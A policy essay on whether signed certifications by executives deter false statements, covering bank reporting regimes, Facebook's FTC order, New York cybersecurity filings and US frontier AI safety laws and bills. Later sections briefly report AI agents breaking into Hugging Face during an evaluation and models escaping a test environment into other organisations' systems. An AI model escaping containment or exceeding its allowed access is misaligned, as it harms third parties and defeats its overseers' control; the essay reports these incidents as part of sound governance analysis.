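Comparing firms that had joined the regime with similar firms that had not yet joined would be more informative than asking managers whether they had improved. Banks joined in March 2016, insurers in December 2018 and most other financial firms in December 2019. Researchers could count how often each group had to correct its regulatory returns before and after joining. The comparison would be imperfect because insurers had been under a lighter version of the rules since 2016 and a small broker's returns are much simpler than a bank's.

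In October 2019 the PRA warned banks' chief executives that it would look more closely at regulatory reporting. In September 2021 it told them that it had found significant deficiencies in how a number of firms prepared their returns, although every bank had by then been required for more than five years to make a named senior manager responsible for its regulatory reporting.

The PRA also fined three banks over misreporting. In November 2019 it fined Citigroup's UK operations £43.9 million for inaccurate capital and liquidity returns between 2014 and 2018. In December 2021 it fined Standard Chartered £46.55 million for repeatedly misreporting a measure of its liquidity and being slow to tell the PRA about one of the errors. The same month it fined Metro Bank £5,376,000, a penalty separate from the FCA's, according to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA decision against former CEO and CFO*.

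These fines show that assigning responsibility for returns to a named manager did not ensure that the returns were right. A finance chief can accept responsibility for a return and still depend on old software, manual spreadsheets and staff who interpret the rules differently. The fines do not show that reporting got worse. Citigroup's errors began before the regime, and the PRA found more problems partly because it was looking harder, just as US restatements rose when auditors began to test controls.

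### Prevention or weak enforcement?

Supporters of the regime can argue that penalties are rare because the regime works. A manager who knows she is responsible for an area has a reason to fix problems early, and a supervisor can ask her to do so long before considering a fine. Regulators can also block unsuitable candidates from senior jobs, which may keep out some of the people most likely to mislead them. There is almost no public evidence of such successes.

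The fines on firms make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the regime had prevented most misconduct, breaches by firms should have become rare too. Instead, the PRA fined three banks for misreporting but none of their senior managers. The FCA did fine Donaldson and Arden, but over Metro's announcement to investors rather than its regulatory returns. The managers responsible for the returns may all have taken reasonable steps, but that would be surprising when their banks made errors serious enough for fines of this size.

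Weak enforcement therefore explains the record on misreporting better than successful prevention does. Enforcement can be weak without regulators being timid, because they have to prove what a reasonable manager would have done, often years later and against a well-funded defence, while a bank will usually settle. A regulator with limited staff can reasonably prefer a £40 million settlement with a bank to a long fight to fine one of its managers £100,000. But each such choice gives managers less reason to think they will be fined personally for a wrong return.

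Fines also understate what managers stand to lose. Staley lost his career and share awards worth more than his fine. Managers may therefore fear an investigation even if they rarely see a colleague punished. That fear is more likely to make them document their decisions than to help them find a coding error. The threat of punishment could have more effect in cases like Metro's, where both executives already knew that the figure was wrong and only had to stop the bank from publishing it without a warning.

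## What happened when executives had to certify technology instead of accounts?

Regulators have fined companies whose technology did not match what their executives had certified, but there seems to be no public case of them also punishing the person who signed. Mark Zuckerberg has to certify Facebook's privacy programme to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. Two executives at each financial firm in New York have to report whether its cybersecurity met the state's rules. In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom can require an online company to name a manager responsible for the information it supplies.

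### Mark Zuckerberg's quarterly certificate

In 2012 the FTC ordered Facebook to stop misrepresenting how it handled users' data. The US government sued the company in 2019 for breaking that order, and Facebook settled for $5 billion without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) also settled any claims that Facebook's officers and directors had broken the 2012 order before 12 June 2019. Zuckerberg therefore faced no penalty for his earlier conduct, although he did take on a new duty under the settlement.

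A judge approved the settlement in April 2020, and the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) took effect that month. It names Zuckerberg as the signer for as long as he runs the company. Within 45 days of the end of each quarter, he and the company's compliance officers must certify that Facebook has a privacy programme that complies "in all material respects" with the order. They must also certify that the company has corrected or disclosed to the FTC any material noncompliance it is aware of. A yearly certificate covers the whole order, which lasts at least 20 years.

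The programme is mostly a set of procedures. Facebook has to assess its privacy risks every year, test its safeguards, and review every new or modified product before launch. For riskier products it must also record which safeguards it rejected and why. Each quarter the compliance officers summarise these reviews for Zuckerberg.

When Zuckerberg signs, the order lets him rely only on his personal knowledge, sub-certifications from the staff who run the programme, and his review of the summaries and of reports on data misuse. Sub-certification is only a custom in US financial reporting, but the order entitles him to rely on it. This is realistic, since he can't inspect all of Facebook's code. It also gives him a good defence if a subordinate's form is wrong and he had no reason to doubt it.

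When it announced the settlement, the FTC warned that a false certification would expose the signers to individual civil and criminal penalties. Its head of enforcement, James Kohm, said there was "no way that the CEO can bury his head in the sand", according to WGBH (2019). However, the order sets no penalty for a false certificate. It requires some other documents to be sworn under penalty of perjury, but not the certificates. Prosecutors would probably have to use the general offence of knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency, which carries up to five years in prison. The order also treats the certificate as the company's own, with Zuckerberg signing "solely in his official capacity". President Bush had complained in 2002 about chief executives who signed merely on the company's behalf.

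### An assessor who can't take management's word

The order also requires an independent assessor to examine the privacy programme, first after six months and then every two years. Facebook chooses the assessor, but the FTC can reject its choice, and Facebook can remove an assessor only with the approval of a committee of independent directors. The assessor meets that committee every quarter without managers present. The assessor may not base any finding primarily on "assertions or attestations" by management, and has to list the evidence behind each finding. Zuckerberg's certificate, by contrast, is based almost entirely on what his staff tell him.

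Facebook hired the consulting firm Protiviti, which reported "gaps and weaknesses" in the programme in July 2021, according to Insurance Journal (2023). In May 2023 the FTC (2023) accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the order. It cited Protiviti's findings and two specific failures. Some app developers had kept access to users' data until mid-2020, although Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut them off if a user had not opened their app for 90 days. And from late 2017 to mid-2019, children on Messenger Kids could sometimes join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved.

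In its announcement, the FTC did not accuse Zuckerberg of signing a false certificate, perhaps because of the timing. The quarterly certificates began with July to September 2021, the first full quarter after the order's first anniversary. Both specific failures had ended by then, and Protiviti had already reported. If the gaps Protiviti found were serious and lasted into the autumn, the first certificate may have been wrong. Outsiders can't tell, because the public version of the FTC's allegations is heavily redacted and doesn't make clear what the gaps were, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three* (2023) points out.

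Meta denies breaking the order. In its formal response, Meta (2024) argued that it had disclosed the coding errors itself and that the FTC was wrong to treat gaps in a programme as proof that it was ineffective. Appel (2023) reported that the alleged violations came to light after the independent assessment. Appel's account seems right for the gaps in the programme, but if Meta's is accurate, the company reported the two specific failures itself.

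The FTC proposed to bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also wanted to stop Meta from launching any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied and had no material gaps. Zuckerberg's certificate would not have been enough, which suggests the FTC trusted the assessor more than him.

Since then Meta and the FTC have mostly argued about who may change the settlement. Judge Timothy Kelly ruled in November 2023 that he had no jurisdiction over the FTC's order, but an appeals court reversed him in May 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). In February 2026 Meta renewed its request to block the FTC (the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report*, 2026), arguing that the agency cannot alter a court's final judgment (MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle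 With FTC Over Teen Data*). The government replied in April that Meta had settled under a law that lets the FTC modify its own orders (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt*, 2026). A lawyer for Meta has told a federal judge in Washington that his court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). More than five years after Protiviti's report, there is no public ruling on whether the programme Zuckerberg certifies complies with the order.

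### New York's yearly cybersecurity certificate

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms, and is also responsible for the state's new AI law. Its cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR Part 500, dates from 2017. Each April, a firm files either a certification that it materially complied with the rule in the previous year or an acknowledgment that it did not, which lists the sections it broke and says when it will fix the problems. Since NYDFS amended the rule in 2023, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer have both had to sign the filing.

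Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail* explains that a certificate under section 500.17 of New York's cybersecurity rule must rest on "data and documentation sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate" compliance. The firm must keep these records for five years but doesn't send them to NYDFS. A US finance chief can certify the accounts "based on my knowledge", but an executive who certifies under the New York rule needs records that prove the statement. Not having them is itself a breach, even if the firm's security is excellent.

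The clearest false certificates came from First Unum, an insurer. Part 500 generally requires multi-factor authentication, which means that users need a second proof of identity besides a password to log in, such as a code sent to a phone. First Unum had not finished installing this when it had its first security incident, but it certified compliance. By the time of a second incident it had installed the system, but a configuration error let more internet addresses skip the extra check than the firm had intended, and it again certified compliance. First Unum and another insurer, Paul Revere, paid $1.8 million and had to hire an outside firm to audit their login security, according to Linklaters' *NYDFS to Covered Entities*.

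Linklaters suggests that NYDFS might have forgiven a slow installation and a wrong setting, but would not tolerate what it saw as a false certification. Anyone at First Unum who asked could have learned that the installation was unfinished. The wrong setting was much harder to notice, because the firm had the system switched on and it presumably worked for most people who logged in, so an executive could have asked sensible questions, received honest answers and still signed a false statement.

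NYDFS fined the lender Residential Mortgage Services $1.5 million in March 2021, after its examiners found that the firm had not reported an email breach. Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments* (2021) described the case as a sign of closer scrutiny to come, and later penalties supported that prediction. In August 2025 the insurance administrator Healthplex paid $2 million after an intruder got into a mailbox that held more than 100,000 emails, according to Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*. Eight car insurers paid $19 million in total after intruders took drivers' details through their online quotation pages (*Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*). Delta Dental agreed in April 2026 to pay $2.25 million over a 2023 data breach, according to Willkie's *NYDFS reaches $2.25 million cybersecurity settlement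 with Delta Dental* (2026).

The company paid the penalty in all these cases. When NYDFS sets a penalty, it considers whether the firm gave false or misleading information and how far its "senior governing body" took part in the violations (NYDFS's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 500.20*). An executive's conduct can therefore increase the firm's fine, but NYDFS does not appear to have fined anyone personally for signing a false certificate. Whether the firm or the executive is fined matters less at small firms, because the person who signs may also own much of the company. Order Express, for example, paid $250,000 in 2026 for an inadequate risk assessment. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) estimates that the fine was probably at least 3.3% of the company's annual revenue.

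### A manager who answers for the reply

Under section 103 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can require a company that receives an information request to name a senior manager who is in a position to make sure the company complies. Ofcom might ask how many children use a service, for example, or how it checks their ages.

A company commits an offence if it fails to comply with the request, or knowingly or recklessly gives materially false information. Deliberately destroying information, or encrypting it so that Ofcom can't understand it, is also an offence. The named manager is guilty of the company's offence too, unless he or she took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum sentence for the most serious offences is two years in prison.

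This is harsher than the duty of responsibility for British bankers, which exposes a careless manager only to a regulator's penalty. But a manager is liable for a false answer only if the company knew it was false or was reckless, so an honest mistake about the technology does not make the manager liable.

An earlier Ofcom case shows how such a mistake can happen. The company behind OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, used software that estimated a user's age from a photograph. It told Ofcom that anyone who looked younger than 23 had to prove their age in another way, but the software was actually set to 20. The company learned this from its supplier in January 2024 and told Ofcom, which fined it £1.05 million in March 2025 under older rules for video sites. Those rules did not involve a named manager, who would have had a good reason to check the setting with the supplier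 before the company replied.

The named-manager power also has a gap, because the company supplies the name in its reply and a company that doesn't reply names nobody. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring information requests under the Act. Ofcom does not seem to have announced any prosecution of a named manager by the end of that year.

### Certifying what nobody fully understands

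| | Facebook order | New York rule | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the executive answers for | Privacy programme complies; no undisclosed breach | Firm complied with the cybersecurity rule, or where it did not | Company's replies to Ofcom |
| Standard | Compliance "in all material respects" | Material compliance, with records to prove it | All reasonable steps to prevent an offence by the company |
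| Who checks | Independent assessor, every two years | State examiners | Ofcom |
| How problems came to light | Assessor's report; company's own disclosures | Mostly through intrusions | No public case about a named manager; OnlyFans learned of its error from a supplier |
| Who has paid | Nobody yet under the 2020 order | Companies | Companies |

Executives who sign company accounts don't fully understand them either, but accountants have had a long time to make the figures checkable. Cash in the accounts should match the bank's records, and the balance sheet describes a single day. Software is harder to certify because it keeps changing during the quarter that Zuckerberg's certificate covers, and because one wrong setting can make a broad statement false.

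Suppose a firm has 400 ways to log in to its systems, and each has a 99.9% chance of having the right settings. If errors occur independently, the chance that all 400 are right is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%. Even with security this good, an executive who certified every year that all 400 were right would be wrong about one year in three. If each had a 99% chance of being right, the certification would be true less than 2% of the time.

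Regulators therefore have to accept material compliance, which leaves room to dispute which faults are material. Meta did this when it distinguished a gap from an ineffective programme. A similar dispute over "past due" loans freed Wilmington Trust's executives, and an executive charged over a privacy certificate could use the same defence. The New York rule is less open to this defence because it names particular safeguards, and an inspector can test whether a login requires a second proof of identity.

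Narrower statements would be easier to sign honestly. A security chief could certify that her staff had tried to log in from 500 outside addresses with only a password, and had failed every time. She could check that by reading the test results, and such a test might have caught First Unum's error. However, it would not show whether an attacker could get in some other way. An executive who can vouch confidently for specific tests can still vouch only vaguely for the safety of the whole system, which is what the public would most like to know about.

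The signature itself did not expose the problem in any of these cases. An outside assessor, an examiner, a supplier or an intruder found it, or the company admitted it. The certificates may still be useful, because a firm that fixes its login system before its chief executive signs never appears in a list of fines. New York could provide better evidence by counting how many firms admit each year that they did not comply. If almost none do, while intruders keep finding missing safeguards at firms that certified compliance, many executives are signing without checking.

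## What must AI developers declare today, and who signs?

None of the three US state laws on frontier AI requires an executive to sign a safety report. California, New York and Illinois all require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and forbid them to mislead anyone about it, but only the company pays the penalty. In 2024, California came close to requiring an officer's signature. Executives of listed AI companies do sign reports to investors, and those signatures cover some claims about safety.

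### Three state laws

Only California's law is fully in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July, the first state law to require a yearly outside audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Developers must register in Illinois from January 2027 but do not need a published framework or an auditor until 2028.

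The three laws share most of their wording. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing, without human oversight, what would be a serious crime, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

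A large developer publishes a frontier AI framework, which describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects its models from theft. With each new model it also publishes a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. Normally every three months, it sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

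The table is based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What large developers publish | Framework; transparency report with each new model | Same as California | Same, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted copy |
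| What they file | Internal-use risk summaries; safety incidents within 15 days | Internal-use risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours; owners and contacts every two years | Internal-use risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours; owners and contacts every year; redacted audit report |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; for some filings, also the attorney general |
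| False statement | Materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or (large developers) whether it follows its framework | Same as California | Same as California |
| Exception | Statement made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances | Same as California | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
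| Who signs | Nobody | Nobody | The lead auditor |
| Liability of executives | None in the Act | None in the Act | None in the Act |

New York and Illinois make each large developer name three contacts, but the main contact only has to receive the government's questions. Illinois goes a little further towards the UK approach by requiring the developer's auditor to assess its internal controls, including whether the company has designated senior staff to run them and given those staff enough power. The designated staff do not become liable for anything, however.

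New York might be able to require a signature without a new law. Its AI office decides the form of the developers' disclosure statements and may consider further reporting requirements. The office is part of the department that already requires every financial firm to have two of its executives sign its cybersecurity filing. But the Act does not mention signatures, so a developer could challenge a rule that made its chief executive certify a safety report.

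Prosecutors can also use older laws against a person who knowingly files a false statement. In New York, it is a crime to give a public office a document for its files knowing it contains a false statement. That would cover a false incident report, though probably not a transparency report on the company's website.

Executives of large developers may also find it hard to claim they didn't know about a danger. California and Illinois require these developers to let their safety staff report dangers anonymously, and to share the reports at least once a quarter with their officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses.

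### Whose good faith?

The state bans on false statements also apply outside official documents. A company may have to pay a penalty if its chief executive wrongly tells an interviewer that its model cannot help anyone make a chemical weapon.

The exception protects a statement only if it was both sincere and reasonable, so a careless company is still liable. This is stricter than section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which punishes only officers who know that a report is deficient. But the $1 million penalty is small, less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any developer large enough to face it. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million and no good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. Smaller frontier developers are also forbidden to lie about catastrophic risk, but the laws set no penalty if they do.

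Suppose a developer sends 1,000 dangerous biology requests to a new model, and the model's safeguards block 990 of them. The developer then retrains the model to be more helpful and releases it with a report that gives the block rate as 99%. The released version blocks 870 of the 1,000.

If nobody repeated the test, the company sincerely believed the figure, but a court might find it unreasonable to publish an old result without mentioning the retraining. If the report's author had seen the new figure, the company could hardly claim good faith. The case is harder to judge if an engineer repeated the test but the people who wrote the report never heard about it. None of the three laws specifies whose good faith counts. If an officer had to sign the report, a court could at least start with what that officer knew and asked.

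### SB 1047 and perjury

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, the California state senator who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047. Early versions of the bill would have required developers of the largest models to send a new state agency a yearly certification of compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign it and describe how they had verified compliance, including what materials they had reviewed.

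Investors and start-up founders attacked the clause, warning that developers could go to prison for misjudging what a model could do. Wiener replied that perjury applies only to people who knowingly lie. He was mostly right, since California courts have long held that an honest mistake is not perjury. But the state's penal code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to one the speaker knows to be false. This is a problem for an officer who has to vouch for a model whose abilities nobody fully understands.

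Early versions of the bill made this worse by letting a developer avoid most of the requirements if it certified, also under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in a model. That certification was partly a prediction about what other people would manage to do with the model. Adding the words "based on my knowledge", which Sarbanes-Oxley uses when officers certify that accounts are accurate, would have answered much of the objection.

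In August 2024 the legislature removed the penalty of perjury and the new agency from the bill. Developers would instead have sent the attorney general an unsworn statement of compliance, still signed by the chief technology officer or a more senior officer. The bill passed, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main objection, that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were, did not concern the signature. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, nevertheless dropped the signature requirement.

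### The bills in Congress

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. It went to committee as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or knowingly give a false impression in its transparency report. Unlike the state laws, this ban covers immaterial inaccuracies, but it does not cover interviews, blog posts or the frontier AI framework. The bill also excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, which is odd because people rarely act in good faith when they make a statement they know is inaccurate.

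The company would pay up to $1 million a day for each violation (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). If each day a false report stayed online counted as a continuing violation, the penalty for 30 days could reach $30 million, far more than under the state laws.

No officer of the developer would have to sign a certification under the July text. Outsiders would:

- **The auditor.** Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework, and the lead auditor would certify the results.
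- **The verifier.** The very largest developers would also hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Its lead partner would certify that its report was accurate and omitted nothing material.

If the verifier recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe in writing what it was doing about them. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. The developer would not have to sign its own description, even though it knows the company better than the verifier does. A verifier could lose its licence for a false certificate, but the bill sets no fine for the partner who signed it, and it protects verifiers from most lawsuits.

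Under the July text, individuals could go to prison in one situation. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone, including an executive, who wilfully broke the order or directed others to break it could get up to 10 years. An executive who lied about the model beforehand would not face prison under this bill, but if the lie was in a document sent to the Commerce Department, prosecutors could still use the general offence of making false statements to a federal agency.

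By 4 December there was a revised FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and two stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from enforcing new requirements that developers disclose catastrophic risks.

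Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues mention no officer's certification in any of the three proposals, but their comparison is short and could easily have left one out.

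A signature would probably matter most under the MONITOR Act. Before a model goes on sale, the developer has to describe its tests and their results in an application for approval, and the government will act on that description. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government's own staff would test the model, so the government would depend less on what the company reports.

### A pledge and a deadline

The Joint Commitment of 29 September 2026 sets no penalty for signatories who break it. Signing a pledge also differs from certifying a report, because the signer promises future action, which nobody can check against the facts on the day of signing. The Federal Trade Commission can still treat a company's broken promise to the public as deceptive, and it obtained its 2012 order against Facebook on that basis. A listed company that falsely told investors it was keeping a safety pledge could also face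 a securities claim.

The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. Illinois will require this a year later.

Auditors depend on what the company gives them. In a financial audit, the chief executive and chief financial officer sign a letter to the auditor confirming that they have provided all relevant records, and SEC rules forbid officers of listed companies from misleading the auditor. The Illinois law gives safety auditors access to the material they need but does not require such a letter. Some auditors may still ask for one, because the law requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards.

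### What Anthropic's officers signed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. Before a company can sell shares to the public, it must file a registration statement describing its business, accounts and risks. The chief executive, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer and most of the directors must sign it.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes these people personally liable to investors. If the registration statement contained a material misstatement when it took effect, buyers of the shares can sue everyone who signed it, all the directors and the banks that sold the shares. Buyers do not have to prove that a signer knew of the error, and usually do not have to show that they read the document. The company has almost no defence, but a signer can avoid liability by proving that she investigated reasonably and had good reason to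 believe the statement was true. This is close to the reversed burden of proof that the UK Parliament dropped for bankers, although a signer who fails to meet it owes damages rather than a regulator's fine.

In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal judge in New York applied section 11 to the officers and directors of a bowling-alley builder. He held that a director who signed was liable whether or not he had read or understood the document. Ebbers's claim that he did not know accounting would not have protected him in such a suit.

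Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $80, and the price falls to $60 when investors learn that the registration statement omitted a failed safety test. The signers could owe up to $20 a share, or $2 billion, less any part of the fall that they can prove had another cause. In practice the company and its insurers nearly always pay, though WorldCom's outside directors paid roughly $25 million of their own money in 2005.

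Section 11 reaches some claims about safety, but several things limit it:

- **The document.** It covers the registration statement, not a safety report on the company's website, unless the company makes that report part of the filing.
- **The reader.** A misstatement has to be material to investors, not to the public. A failed test that could delay a product probably would be. A small risk of killing strangers matters legally only as far as it affects the value of the shares.
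- **The wording.** Courts usually dismiss claims about phrases such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead anyone. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company hides facts that undermine it. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" could therefore be misleading if the safeguards had failed their only test.

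Companies can also protect themselves by warning investors about almost everything, but a warning that something might happen can mislead if it already has. Google's parent, Alphabet, found a flaw that had exposed users' data on its social network, Google+, and then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

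After the listing, Anthropic's chief executive and finance chief must also certify its periodic reports, including the parts about safety, and the disclosure controls behind them. If the safety team found a failure that investors needed to know about and the two officers were never told, their statement that the controls were effective could be wrong even if the accounts were accurate.

Statements outside these filings can also lead to personal penalties. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was safe, although it knew of a safety problem with the flight-control software. The SEC accused Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, of misleading investors, but only through negligence. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. This is perhaps the best precedent for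 an AI company whose chief executive makes careless claims about safety, but the law applied here protects investors, and the public only indirectly. A developer that stays private has no periodic reports to certify and no registration statement for a public offering, though it is still barred from defrauding its investors.

### Alleged breaches

Some accusations against AI companies concern late reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a pledge it had made with other developers at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. The pledge had no penalty, so nobody had to decide who was right. A large developer that published its report that late today would probably break SB 53, which requires the report by the time of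 release.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as its first with "high" cybersecurity capability. The group alleged that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards in case such a model acted against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested this one could not.

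This resembles the dispute over "past due" loans that freed Wilmington Trust's executives, but the bank benefited from a regulator's vague wording, whereas an AI developer writes the framework it has to follow. The developer has a reason to write vaguely unless courts interpret unclear passages against it. The Midas Project could not test its reading in court, because only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53.

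California has since sued OpenAI over a July 2026 break-in, in which the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The suit, filed on 16 November, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". The allegation concerns how the company built and contained its systems, and does not depend on anyone having lied. No court has ruled on it.

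A developer may not have to report an event like this. Under all three state laws, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt.

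## Would signed attestations by AI executives deter misstatement?

Signed attestations would probably deter some false statements about recorded facts, such as which tests a developer ran, if someone outside the company checks them. They would do much less to deter false claims that a model is safe, because it would rarely be possible to prove that the signer knew otherwise. An application for a licence to train a large model would contain both kinds of statement, and an executive who signs once would vouch for both in the same way.

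US law does not yet require a licence to train a model. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the Trump administration's steps since April 2026 amount to de facto licensing, although the June executive order disclaims any intention to require licences. The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives would bar a large developer from developing a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but that statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts and does not describe the model.

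### One licence application

Suppose a law requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁷ computing operations. A developer applies to train a model with 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations, and its chief executive signs the application. The application states that the company's last model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, one-eighth as many, that staff ran 400 tests for dangerous capabilities on that model, and that the company has had two safety incidents. It also describes how staff will test the new model during training and protect it from theft, and states that the run will be safe.

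The new model hasn't been built when the executive signs. All the test results come from a smaller model, so the statement about its safety is a forecast.

**Recorded facts** are the easiest part to check. If a developer declares that its last training run used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, on 75,000 chips each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run should have lasted ten million seconds, or about 116 days. If the chips' logs show 232 days at that speed, the true figure is twice the declared one. But the law has to define which computation counts. The FRONTIER Act's July text includes later fine-tuning as well as the original run, so a developer couldn't leave fine-tuning out.

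Test results are also matters of record, but they are harder to verify. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer reporting that a model refuses 94% of harmful requests. An outsider needs the requests, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model to check this figure. Developers typically withhold the requests, but a regulator could demand them in confidence.

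Executives can be less certain about incidents, because the company may not have noticed them all. According to CFO Dive, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had escaped from a testing environment and got into other organisations' systems, and that it had discovered this only in a later review. An executive who signed a list of incidents before that review could honestly have left these out.

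Descriptions of controls range from checkable to vague. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research group that tests AI models, has the developer run light tests each time effective computing power doubles, after each later phase of training and before giving the model new tools. In a hypothetical run where computing power doubles three times between the last model and the new one, a reviewer could check whether staff ran the tests at each doubling.

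When the executive signs the application, though, those tests are only planned. Her description of them is false only if she does not intend to run them, which is hard to prove. The licence could solve this by requiring a short new attestation at each doubling, once the tests have been run. Each attestation would need a date and a model version, because developers change their models almost weekly (Ball, 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*).

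The public cares most about judgments and forecasts. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, such as a test score, from normative ones, such as that a model is safe enough to release. They find that the claims with the most serious consequences tend to have the least reproducible evidence. For example, when a developer reports that outside testers found no significant help with making weapons, it almost never publishes the testers' method or its reason for choosing the threshold for "significant".

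The FRONTIER Act's July text defines risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. But nobody can measure these probabilities well, so two honest experts could reach opposite conclusions. To prove that an executive had lied, a prosecutor would need something like an email in which she admitted that she thought the run was dangerous. Even a disaster would not be proof, since she might sincerely have thought the risk was tiny.

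Developers can turn some judgments into measurements. In METR's template, a model reaches the cyberattack threshold when it succeeds half the time on problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. An officer could truthfully certify that a model solved 20% of these problems, but whether eight hours is the right threshold is still a matter of opinion.

| Statement | Is there a standard? | Can the signer know? | Can anyone check? | Could falsehood be proved? |
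|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | Yes, if the law defines what counts | Yes, from logs | Yes, against chip and electricity records | Yes |
| Tests run and their results | For some tests | Yes, if records name the version tested | Yes, with access to the model and the test | Usually |
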